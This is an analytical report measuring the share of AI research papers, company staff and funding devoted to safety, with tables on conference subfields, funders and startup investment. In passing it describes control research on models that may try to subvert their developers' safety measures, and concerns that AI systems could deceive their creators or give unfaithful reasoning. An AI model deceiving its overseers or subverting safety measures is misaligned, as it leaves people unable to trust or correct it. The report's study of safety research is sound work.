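| Subfield | What it covers | Papers, 2019–2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Working out what happens inside a model | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as people intend | 457 | 20% |
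| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause errors | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | Attacking models to find their weaknesses | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | Blocking harmful requests and outputs | 199 | 9% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 | 7% |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Measuring whether a model could do serious harm | 55 | 2% |
| Monitoring | Watching what a model does while in use | 53 | 2% |
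| Scheming and deception | Models that mislead people or hide their aims | 34 | 1% |
| Control | Limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do | 9 | 0.4% |
| Model organisms | Models built with a deliberate flaw, for study | 5 | 0.2% |
| Biorisk | Help with making biological weapons | 3 | 0.1% |
| Five others | Including policy and groups of interacting AI systems | 108 | 5% |

Adversarial robustness was the largest subfield from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, monitoring and deception hardly existed at these conferences in the early years.

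The two largest subfields, interpretability and alignment training, make up almost half of the total, and both have uses besides safety. An engineer might study the inside of a model to make it faster or more accurate. Companies also use alignment training to turn a raw language model into an assistant they can sell, and a better method may improve the product more than it improves safety. Without interpretability, the safety share for all years falls from 4.2% to 3.0%, and without alignment training as well it falls to 2.2%.

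Whether to leave them out depends on what the share should measure. If it should measure how much research could help with misaligned models, both belong in it, because a technique works just as well if its inventor had other motives. But as a measure of how many researchers are worried about catastrophe, 4.2% is too high. The creators considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) but decided against it because language models judged this poorly and people sometimes disagreed about it.

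The small numbers for control and model organisms are more surprising. Control research looks for ways to get useful work from a model that may be trying to subvert its developers' safety measures, which is close to the central worry in frontier safety. Yet the Tracker found only nine control papers at the three conferences in eight years. Much of this work appears elsewhere. *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of a review of safety research in 2025, lists 22 papers on control, more than twice as many.

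Safety researchers' habit of publishing outside conferences may not be the only reason for the gap. Control is only a few years old, and conferences are slow to publish new work. The model also assigned each paper to a single subfield, so it could have classified some control papers as monitoring. The proceedings therefore don't show that only a handful of people work on control, but a researcher who follows the field through its main conferences will see hundreds of papers on interpretability and almost none on control.

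### Who writes and pays for the papers

The Tracker's creators also searched the full text of the safety papers for names from a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and used a language model to classify each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a mere mention. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 papers they could retrieve had a confirmed connection to at least one of these groups.

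The creators attributed each paper to the organisation that appeared to lead it. MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors, had the most papers with 48, followed by Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The ranking favours MATS and Mila, because the creators credited MATS with papers that mention it only in the acknowledgements and admit that they were more generous to Mila than to companies. Company researchers co-authored many more papers than their employers led.

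Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, is by far the most important philanthropic funder of this work. It was thanked in 120 papers, about 5% of the total, compared with 10 for the Long-Term Future Fund and 8 for the Future of Life Institute. The real figure is higher, because the search missed some acknowledgements and grants that pay for an organisation's salaries may never appear in a paper. Even so, a great many safety papers probably have no connection to the philanthropists who specialise in the subject.

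Outsiders seem to be responsible for most of the recent growth. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a listed organisation or funder behind them, or 56%. In 2026 it was 150 of 954, or 16%. (The creators could not retrieve the other 45.)

The figure for 2019 means very little, because one paper more or less would change it by several percentage points. Chance alone would rarely turn a true share of 16% into five out of nine, so the bigger worry is which papers the model recognised as safety papers. In 2019, safety organisations were among the few places that wrote about AI in today's terms, so their papers would have been the easiest to identify. If the model missed 20 safety papers from elsewhere, the real share was 5 out of 29, or 17%, and there was no decline.

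The totals are better evidence of a decline. If about 600 papers have a connection and 150 of those are from 2026, the other 450 are among the roughly 1,300 papers from 2019 to 2025. That is about a third, twice the 2026 proportion. This calculation assumes that both figures are based on the same test of a connection, which is not entirely clear from the summary.

The paper concludes that safety groups should now put more effort into improving the quality and relevance of other researchers' work, and less into increasing the number of papers. That makes sense if researchers outside these groups are working on roughly the right problems, but less so if many of them are improving chatbots and labeling the work alignment. The published totals don't break down each subfield by funding, so they can't show which is the case.

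Chinese institutions have become much more prominent. Stanford HAI found 812 responsible AI papers from China and 394 from the United States in 2025, compared with 322 and 788 a year earlier. Stanford HAI notes that China also leads in AI publications overall, but it is odd that American output halved in one year while the total grew by 19%. A change in how the data record authors' countries might be partly responsible. The shift towards China is easier to believe than its size, because a much larger database at Georgetown University also shows it. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranked Tsinghua University fifth among producers of AI safety articles in that database for 2018 to 2023, and ETO's list for 2019 to 2024 ranked it second.

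### The Georgetown estimate of 2%

People still quote an older estimate from the Georgetown database that only 2% of AI research is about safety. It comes from the university's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which studies scientific literature as a whole. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022. An update for 2018 to 2023 raised the number to about 45,000, but the share was still about 2%.

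ETO said no widely accepted definition of AI safety research exists, so it wrote its own, which was very broad, and trained a machine-learning model to find articles that fit it. Prominent topics included data poisoning (corrupting the data a model learns from), explainable machine learning and gender bias. ETO warned that its counts are estimates and that the model sometimes includes articles it shouldn't. The counts also leave out articles published only in Chinese.

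ETO counts far more safety papers than the Tracker, which has only 114 for 2019 to 2022. Yet ETO's percentage is lower than Stanford HAI's 8%, although both use broad definitions. The main reason is probably that ETO's percentage is a share of all AI research, which includes many articles that apply existing methods to problems like crop disease or medical scans. Their authors have little reason to write about safety, whereas the leading conferences attract people who study the methods themselves.

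ETO fairly called safety "a drop in the bucket", but the 2% figure doesn't show that safety research was growing faster than AI research as a whole. ETO reported that safety research grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022, roughly quadrupling. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, AI research as a whole more than doubled in the same period. If it grew to between 2 and 2.5 times its initial size, safety's share rose to about 1.7 to 2.1 times its initial level.

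Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) reported that safety accounted for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese papers. Semafor also noted that ETO's parent organisation, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which wants more safety research. That funding doesn't seem to have led ETO to make safety look neglected, because ETO chose a definition so broad that it probably overstates the amount of work on severe risks.

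All of these data end in 2023, before the 2024 jump in the conference counts. The 2% figure is a reasonable estimate for its period but is too old to describe AI research in 2026.

### What people talked about at NeurIPS 2025

Researchers may discuss different topics at conferences from those they write papers about. Alex Reisner, who covered NeurIPS 2025 in San Diego for The Atlantic, thought the conversation there was mostly about the wrong dangers. Landymore's *AI Industry Insiders Living in Fear of What They’re Creating* summarises Reisner's article as saying that many people at the conference spoke in grand terms about the risks of AGI and overlooked the harm AI was already doing.

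Reisner's main example was Yoshua Bengio, one of the field's most famous researchers and the founder of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safe AI. Bengio worried that future systems might deceive their creators, and that powerful people might use them to manipulate public opinion. He put catastrophic harms "three to 10 or 20 years" away. Reisner complained that Bengio did not mention how fake videos were already affecting politics or seriously discuss the mental-health problems of chatbot users.

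The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a similar complaint in a keynote about whether people were having the wrong nightmares about AI. When an audience member objected that everyone already knew about problems such as addiction to chatbots, Tufekci disagreed: "I keep seeing people discuss mass unemployment versus human extinction." Princeton Sociology's *Zeynep Tufekci Delivers Keynote Address at neurIPS 2025 in San Diego, CA* (2025) put the audience at nearly 10,000.

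However, only about 6% of the papers at the three big conferences in 2025 were on frontier safety, and many of those studied current models, for example by attacking them or examining how they work. Research on fairness and privacy had certainly not disappeared. Reisner's article acknowledges that many developers are thinking about tangible problems, but says that "imagined" ones dominate public conversation, including among the most prominent developers. A reporter at a conference with more than 5,000 papers will naturally spend more time with well-known speakers than in front of posters. At HumanX, there was a similar gap between what people talked about and what was on the programme.

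Calling these dangers imagined is contentious. Reisner objected to Anthropic and OpenAI describing chatbots as "unfaithful" and "dishonest", and saw this as part of an obsession with the idea that a computer is a mind. But in this research, "unfaithful" is a technical term meaning that the reasoning a model writes down does not match what produced its answer. Researchers can test for that in existing models without assuming anything about minds. Reisner's criticism of priorities is stronger, since people who worry about deceptive AI can also mention fake videos.

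Talk of AGI had also spread less far than it might seem. In an informal poll at NeurIPS, a visitor asked 38 people around the conference hall what the letters AGI stand for, and only 63% knew.

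## Safety in AI companies' publications and staffing

The leading AI companies publish proportionally more safety research than the leading universities, but few of their employees work on safety. Between January 2020 and March 2025, about 15% of the generative AI papers from five companies concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12% of those from six American universities. A columnist reportedly estimated in March 2026 that full-time safety workers made up 3.4% of the staff of four AI companies.

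The share of publications probably overstates how much of the companies' research goes to safety, because companies publish a lot of their safety research and keep most of their work on improving frontier models secret. The share of staff probably understates it, because the staff total includes salespeople, lawyers and other employees who don't do research.

### Papers from five companies and six universities

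*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) analysed 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington). The study classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

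Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. The team selected those whose titles or abstracts contained a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". OpenAlex had no papers from Anthropic, so they also collected papers and research blog posts from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They did not do this for Meta, and they warn that the data therefore probably understate the companies' influence.

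To find the safety papers, they first kept any paper that used at least one of 23 terms, which ranged from "safety" and "alignment" to "control", "testing" and "trust". This removed about half. An OpenAI language model then judged which of the remaining papers were about safety and put each of those in one of eight categories. The paper names three different OpenAI models for this step in different places, so nobody could repeat the sorting exactly, and it gives no error rate. Its definition of safety includes anything that makes models safer or more reliable, so the 15% is better read as the share of papers on responsible AI than on frontier safety.

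The companies wrote 383 safety papers and 2,157 others, so safety papers made up 15.1% of their total. The universities wrote 795 safety papers and 6,104 others, a share of 11.5%. These shares are easy to miscalculate because the "All Generative AI" row in the paper's main table leaves out the safety papers. Dividing by that row would give 17.8% and 13.0%.

For most of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues adjust for authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This barely changes the shares, but it shows that the company average mostly reflects research from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Google DeepMind, which here includes the rest of Google, wrote 63% of the adjusted company papers, and Microsoft wrote 24%. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote about 4% each.

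OpenAI and Anthropic are much more influential than that suggests. Like Google DeepMind, each had far more citations for its safety research than any of the six universities. The data also seem to omit OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations, so OpenAI's lead should be even larger. All of its papers in the data had fewer than 18,000 citations combined.

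### Research before and after release

The companies' safety research concentrates on aligning and testing models, and research in both areas grew quickly. Strauss and colleagues object that most of this work studies models in the laboratory, while much of the harm occurs after release, when people use the models for medical advice, financial decisions or companionship.

To measure the gap, researchers searched all the papers, not just the safety ones, for keywords linked to high-stakes uses and risks. After adjustment for authorship, 67 of the companies' 1,527 papers (4%) and 217 of the universities' 3,578 (6%) matched.

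| Subject | Company papers | Share of 1,527 | University papers | Share of 3,578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
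| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

(The rows add up to slightly more than the totals, presumably because some papers match more than one subject.)

Medicine, misinformation and finance account for the whole difference between companies and universities. These subjects make up 1.7% of the companies' papers and 4.0% of the universities'. Several of these universities have medical and business schools, which probably explains part of the gap. In the other five subjects the companies are slightly ahead, at 2.9% against 2.2%, mainly because they publish twice as large a share on accuracy. Companies have a commercial reason to reduce hallucinations (false output presented as fact).

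The keywords are crude. A paper about doctors and patients counts as medical only if it also mentions hospitals, clinicians or health insurance. Any paper with "financial" in the abstract counts under finance, even if it is about a better tool for traders. Only about 40% of the matching papers, and 18% of those in finance, were also in the safety category. The share of company papers that study harm in these areas is therefore probably well below 4%.

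The comparison between companies and universities is weak, but the complaint that both neglect these subjects is stronger. Strauss and colleagues found no papers on people becoming addicted to AI systems or forming relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves. They also used two language models to check the papers on testing. Only 15% to 35% of those papers dealt substantively with problems after release, apparently with little difference between companies and universities.

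They blame this on commercial incentives and on what they call "x-risk" ideology, which they think has drawn companies towards speculative dangers from autonomous models. Someone who takes those dangers seriously might see the same data as good news, since the alignment category includes research on deception and power-seeking. But the category also includes the commercially useful work of making models "functional, helpful, and harmless".

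A narrower count suggests that the companies published little on the gravest risks. In a 2024 mapping of technical safety research, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams included only work on preventing large-scale misuse and accidents, which is close to frontier safety. They found 80 papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or fewer than three a month from the three combined. Strauss and colleagues took some of their data from this mapping.

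Delaney and his co-authors sorted the 80 papers into nine approaches and considered what companies stood to gain from each, such as a better reputation, easier compliance with regulation or a more useful product. They identified three approaches with few or no papers and little prospect of more: model organisms, the safety of many interacting AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Strauss and colleagues also found hardly any research on agent safety up to March 2025. The forecast by Delaney and his co-authors looks too pessimistic about model organisms, which Anthropic has since worked on, though that work is hard to find on the company's main website.

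### The apparent decline at Anthropic

The essay *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) compares three companies using 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index, which starts in 2023.

The author used Gemini Flash 3, a Google language model, to estimate from each title the probabilities that the item was about safety, capabilities or something else. An item counted as safety if the probability of safety rounded up to one. The author then fitted a curve for each company to estimate how its safety share changed over time.

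OpenAI's share rose, Google DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell in what the author called a "very robust downwards trend". This was surprising because many people regard Anthropic as the most safety-minded of the three. The author concluded that Anthropic's reputation rests mostly on its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by current output might rank it level with OpenAI. The author also offered a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic's product teams had become more vocal while its safety research continued as before.

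A reader then pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which the author had not searched. The reader listed 15 examples, with help from an Anthropic model, and said there were many others. Fourteen of the 15 are research or close to it, including work on detecting lies, on whether models' written reasoning is faithful, and on a joint safety test with OpenAI. The other is about a fellowship programme. The author accepted the point and planned a second version.

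These omissions could easily have produced a false decline. Nearly all of the listed posts date from late 2024 or 2025, so leaving them out lowers the recent safety share and hardly affects the earlier one. If Anthropic's main site had 30 posts in the latest year, 12 of them about safety, the share would be 40%. Adding the 14 missing posts would raise it to 59% (26 of 44). A fall from 60% to 40% would then almost disappear, and a fall from 80% to 40% would shrink by about half. Including the missing posts the reader didn't list would reduce the decline further.

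The essay is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic does proportionally less safety research than it used to, but better evidence that safety takes up less of its main blog, which customers are more likely to read. A fair recount would also need to look for separate safety sites at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The rise at OpenAI is also uncertain. With 59 posts in ten years, OpenAI averaged about six a year, so a single post could change one year's share by 17 percentage points. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap. Google DeepMind is even harder to compare with the others, because its index contains formal papers and includes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models.

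### What companies leave unpublished

The larger problem with all these counts is that companies publish different kinds of research at different rates. They have good reason to keep methods for training better models secret, because those methods are valuable to competitors. Safety methods are often less sensitive, and publishing them can help a company's reputation.

Counting papers can greatly overstate a company's share of safety research if its safety researchers publish more often than its other researchers. For example, in a company with 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, 10% of the research staff work on safety. If every safety researcher publishes one paper a year but only one in nine capabilities researchers does, half of the company's papers are about safety.

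The safety share of a company's publications can also rise without any extra safety work. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite press reports that the company was holding research back for competitive reasons. If most of the withheld papers were about capabilities, withholding them would have raised Google DeepMind's safety share.

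Companies withhold some safety research too. Publishing the details of a defence can help people get around it, and a study showing that a product harms its users could be used in a lawsuit. Stanford HAI found that developers rarely report how their frontier models perform on responsible AI benchmarks, and that transparency about such models declined in 2025 after improving the year before. When a company publishes no results for a test, outsiders can't tell whether it didn't run the test or withheld a poor result.

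Product teams also do safety work that seldom becomes a paper, such as building filters, investigating misuse and deciding what an agent may do without asking. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely. The researchers also excluded *system cards*, in which companies describe a model's risks and how they tested for them. That was reasonable in a study of research papers, but companies publish some of their most important safety testing in system cards.

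### How many people work on safety

Staff counts avoid some of these problems because they include safety researchers whose work a company doesn't publish. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". She called her figures a rough estimate and likened investment in safety roles to a rounding error compared with spending on making AI more powerful.

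According to an anonymous summary of Mentat's column *Safety's rounding error*, she counted roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, but did not disclose her method. The summary reports about 200 safety staff at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. If those numbers are correct, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had about 170 between them.

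The figure for xAI fits with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts grade nine AI companies. The index found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI and gave the company an F for existential safety, a category that includes technical research. Anthropic and OpenAI got the best grade in that category, a D+. The institute exists to reduce large-scale risks from technology, so its standards are probably stricter than most people's. It also based its conclusions partly on a survey that xAI did not answer.

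An estimate of the size of the whole safety field, made in September 2025, gave much smaller teams.

| Company | Technical safety staff, 2025 | Governance staff, 2025 | Safety staff reported in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 | – | – |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | – |
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200 |
| xAI | – | – | 2 or 3 |
| All four | 85 | 20 | about 373 |

OpenAI can hardly have gone from 25 safety staff to 200 in six months, so the two counts must cover different groups of staff. The 2025 estimate covered teams working full-time to advance technical safety or interpretability, and its compiler inferred their size partly from research agendas and published work. When a reader was surprised by the low numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the compiler agreed that they might be too low and added that many other employees might work on safety some of the time. The count of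 200 probably also includes people who test models before release, build safeguards or deal with misuse.

The share of the field that seems to work for commercial companies also depends on which definition is used. The 2025 estimate was about 620 technical safety staff worldwide, of whom 90 (15%) worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta. Replacing the 85 at the first three companies with 373 would raise the four companies' share to about 42%. The real figure is probably lower, because some of the 373 may work on policy, and the worldwide estimate leaves out many academics who study safety without belonging to a safety organisation. Even so, companies may well employ a much larger share of the field than the 2025 estimate suggests.

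The 3.4% is a share of all employees, and the companies are hiring a lot of salespeople. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) examined the jobs that leading AI companies were advertising in early March 2026. Sales and related roles made up 31% of open jobs at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The analysis doesn't separate safety from other research, and it covers the jobs companies want to fill rather than their current staff.

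According to Mentat, OpenAI planned to nearly double its workforce in 2026. If it did so and increased its safety staff by 50%, the safety share of its workforce would fall by about a quarter even though the safety team had grown. Comparing safety staff with research staff would be more useful. For example, if 2,500 of the 11,000 employees were researchers, 373 safety workers would equal about 15% of the number of researchers.

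The hiring also helps explain why OpenAI and Anthropic talked about products at HumanX, since both increasingly employ people to find business customers and help them use AI.

### Reorganised teams and computing power

Safety staff are becoming harder to count because companies move them between departments. In 2026 OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left as the company merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* quotes the chief research officer, Mark Chen, as telling staff that safety would have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research department has less power to delay or block a release.

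Both effects are plausible, and a headcount would not measure either. OpenAI would appear to have an enormous safety staff if everyone in Glaese's department were counted, and possibly almost none if only people in separate safety departments were.

The same difficulty came up in August, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had split the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the leaders of its work on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety. The same number of people could have been doing the same work before and after the reported change.

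Other reorganisations have coincided with departures of safety staff. In May 2024, OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, after both of its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left. Mission Alignment, which The Next Web describes as Superalignment's successor, lasted 16 months before OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026.

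Even an accurate headcount would not show how much computing power safety staff can use. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023, it pledged 20% of its computing power. It later said the pledge was to AI safety research in general, not to that team, and referred to a share of the computing resources it "had secured" when it made the pledge.

That wording makes the promise much smaller than it sounds. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold after 2023, a fifth of the original amount would be only 2% of the new total, and devoting that 2% would still keep the promise in full.

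## Investment and grants for safety compared with AI as a whole

Safety's share of the money going into AI in 2026 is either about 1% or more than a quarter, depending on whether Anthropic counts as a safety company. This decision affects the estimate far more than any other choice of definitions or data, because Anthropic reportedly raised $95 billion in two rounds that year, more than 50 times what the main safety philanthropists expected to give.

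Excluding Anthropic, AI safety is a small, fast-growing field funded mostly by donations. Philanthropists expected to give it about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. Startups that sell safety products seem to have raised much less, though the data are poor.

### The totals for AI as a whole

Venture capital is money invested in young companies in return for part-ownership. The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* puts the worldwide total for AI firms at $258.7 billion in 2025, or 61% of all venture capital. AI firms raised almost the same amount in 2021 ($257.3 billion), when it was only about a third of the total. Their share has risen since then because investment in other companies has fallen sharply.

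The five largest deals made up about a quarter of the $258.7 billion, while the median deal was $5 million.

Stanford HAI's AI Index gives a higher figure, $285.9 billion, for private investment in American AI companies alone. The OECD's figure for venture capital in those companies is only $194 billion, probably because private investment is a wider category.

The largest technology companies spend even more from their own funds. *State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that four American companies with huge data centres planned about $733 billion of capital spending in 2026. This figure covers all long-term assets, including those unrelated to AI.

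The three figures overlap, so their sum of almost $1.3 trillion is meaningless. Stanford HAI and the OECD count many of the same deals. Capital spending overlaps with both because startups spend much of what they raise on computing. If an investor puts $1 billion into a startup, the startup pays it to a cloud company, and the cloud company buys chips with it, the same $1 billion is counted as both venture capital and capital spending. Cloud companies also invest in startups, and the OECD includes corporate venture capital.

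Venture capital is the fairest comparison for safety startups because they also raise it, but it understates total AI spending. The OECD cites an experimental estimate that AI-related capital formation in the European Union reached as much as €294 billion in 2023, more than twice the venture capital that AI firms raised worldwide that year.

### Grants

Most grant money for safety comes from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, according to *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These figures exclude biosecurity grants and cover technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding", which means training people and helping organisations get started.

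A commitment is a promise to pay, often over several years. Coefficient Giving's largest safety grant to date is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy models, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Those three grants total almost $300 million, so recipients won't spend a fair part of the $1 billion committed in 2026 until 2027 or later.

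News reports of these grants can be confusing. Stan (2026) writes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant, about half the figure the funder gives. The smaller number may cover one year or an earlier grant.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, estimates how much 11 funders gave in 2025 and would give in 2026.

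| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Six smaller funders | $16–29 million | $50–63 million |
| Total | about $550 million | about $1.8 billion |

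The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is about $50 million higher than the funder's own figure. The bulletin's figure comes from the public grants of two funds, and those grants may include some policy work that Coefficient Giving counts separately.

The forecasts for Longview and the OpenAI Foundation are much less certain. For Longview, which advises wealthy donors, the bulletin took the increase in a total on Longview's website between the end of 2025 and June, and doubled it to get a figure for 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, had announced $130 million of grants and planned to give away $1 billion across all causes. Its "AI resilience" programme also covers biosecurity and AI's effects on young people, so some of the $250 million will go to work that most safety researchers would not call safety. If both forecasts were twice the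 true amount, the total would fall to $1.5 billion.

Some money may also be counted twice, because funders give to one another. The bulletin's compiler thinks this makes little difference to the overall picture. That seems right for small funders but is harder to judge for large ones, which increasingly direct other people's money. Coefficient Giving says in its *2025 Letter from the CEO* that it directed more than $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Good Ventures, its main backer.

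The bulletin leaves out governments. Their programmes are hard to add up, partly because private donors help pay for some of them. Open Philanthropy, for example, provided a quarter of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for safety research in 2023 and 2024. Political support has also become less certain. Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025) said that the international network of government AI safety institutes had collapsed and that the United States and Britain had both replaced the word "safety" with "security".

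AI companies' own safety teams are another large omission. If the roughly 373 safety staff Olson counted at four companies each cost $1 million a year, including computing, the total would be $373 million, about two-thirds of what all the funders in the bulletin gave in 2025. The true cost could be several times higher if the teams run large experiments. Companies also support outside researchers in kind. For example, Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service, which presumably cost the company less than their face value to provide.

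### Safety startups and their investors

A few venture funds now specialise in AI safety. One is the Safe AI Fund, founded by Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Ralston's *How profits can drive AI safety* names three companies the fund has backed. Lucid Computing sells a way to prove where an AI system is running, the AI Underwriting Company develops insurance standards for agents, and Chimera Cybersecurity uses AI to protect small businesses from attacks. The fund has also invested in companies working on biological threats, identity checks, fact-checking and data centre security.

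Little of this funding goes to frontier safety. Lucid's technology might one day help governments enforce limits on where powerful models run. Chimera is an ordinary security company that uses AI, and would not count as an AI security company under a strict definition. Ralston accepts that markets alone probably won't solve problems like misalignment.

He does not give the fund's size, but it invests in early-stage companies, whose funding rounds are small. The OECD puts the average early-stage AI deal in 2025 at $11.8 million, compared with $131 million for later ones. If the fund had paid for 20 entire early-stage rounds of average size, which is unlikely because investors usually share a round, it would have invested $236 million, less than 0.1% of one year's venture capital for AI.

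Philanthropists also invest, which blurs the line between grants and venture capital. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, makes for-profit investments in the areas where it gives grants. Coefficient Giving holds shares in AI and biosecurity companies. The Against Malaria Foundation (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* that Coefficient Giving has promised it some of this future equity, which could help pay for mosquito nets.

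NeuronFeed, a directory of AI companies, has 22 entries under safety in its *Best AI Safety Tools* (2026). Twelve are small companies with a stated amount of funding, and together they have raised about $106 million since they were founded. The largest is Vijil, which has raised $23 million and makes software for keeping agents reliable and secure. Others test models for weaknesses, detect fake voices or insure agents against mistakes.

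The $106 million figure is certainly too low for the whole market. NeuronFeed gives no amounts for several of the better-known companies it lists, including Credo AI, Cyera and Lakera, and leaves out others, such as the security company Alice, which sponsored a session at HumanX. Larger companies have also bought some security startups, and lists of funding rounds don't include acquisition prices. The directory also wrongly includes at least one company, Pano AI, which detects wildfires.

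### Counting Anthropic

NeuronFeed reports that safety startups raised $96.2 billion in 2026. Almost all of it went to one company.

| Company | Raised in 2026, according to NeuronFeed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $95 billion ($30 billion in February and $65 billion in May) | 98.8% |
| Recursive Superintelligence | $1.15 billion | 1.2% |
| Pangram Labs | $9 million | 0.01% |
| Mount | $0.5 million | 0.001% |

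Pangram Labs detects text and images made by AI, and Mount sells insurance for AI. Recursive Superintelligence is an odd inclusion on the list because it is trying to build AI systems that continuously improve themselves, which many safety researchers consider one of the most dangerous things anyone could do. The $1.15 billion listed for it may also be wrong. NeuronFeed lists a $500 million round in April and a $650 million round in May but gives the company's total as $650 million, so the two entries could describe the same round.

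The directory is also inconsistent about Anthropic, listing its total funding as $133.1 billion in one place and "$67.6B+" in another, probably because someone updated one number and forgot the other. The figures differ by about $65 billion, the size of Anthropic's May round, so the directory's totals are hard to trust.

Measuring how much Anthropic matters requires a total for AI funding in 2026, but the year is not over. If other AI firms raise $258.7 billion, the amount all AI firms raised in 2025, adding Anthropic's $95 billion and the $1.8 billion of expected safety grants gives $355.5 billion. Grants and investments are different kinds of money, but these overlap very little, and including the grants raises safety's share.

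| What counts as safety | Amount | Share of $355.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram Labs and Mount | $9.5 million | 0.003% |
| A hundred times as much, to allow for missing startups | $950 million | 0.3% |
| Also all expected grants | $2.75 billion | 0.8% |
| Also Recursive Superintelligence | $3.9 billion | 1.1% |
| Also Anthropic | $98.9 billion | 28% |

Including Anthropic in the safety total multiplies the share by about 25, even after very generous allowances for everything else. Errors in the other numbers have much smaller effects. If other AI firms raised twice as much as assumed, the last two shares would fall to 0.6% and 16%. If governments spent another $1 billion on safety, the 1.1% would become 1.4%. Removing Anthropic from the AI total as well, because it is too unusual to count on either side, gives 1.5%.

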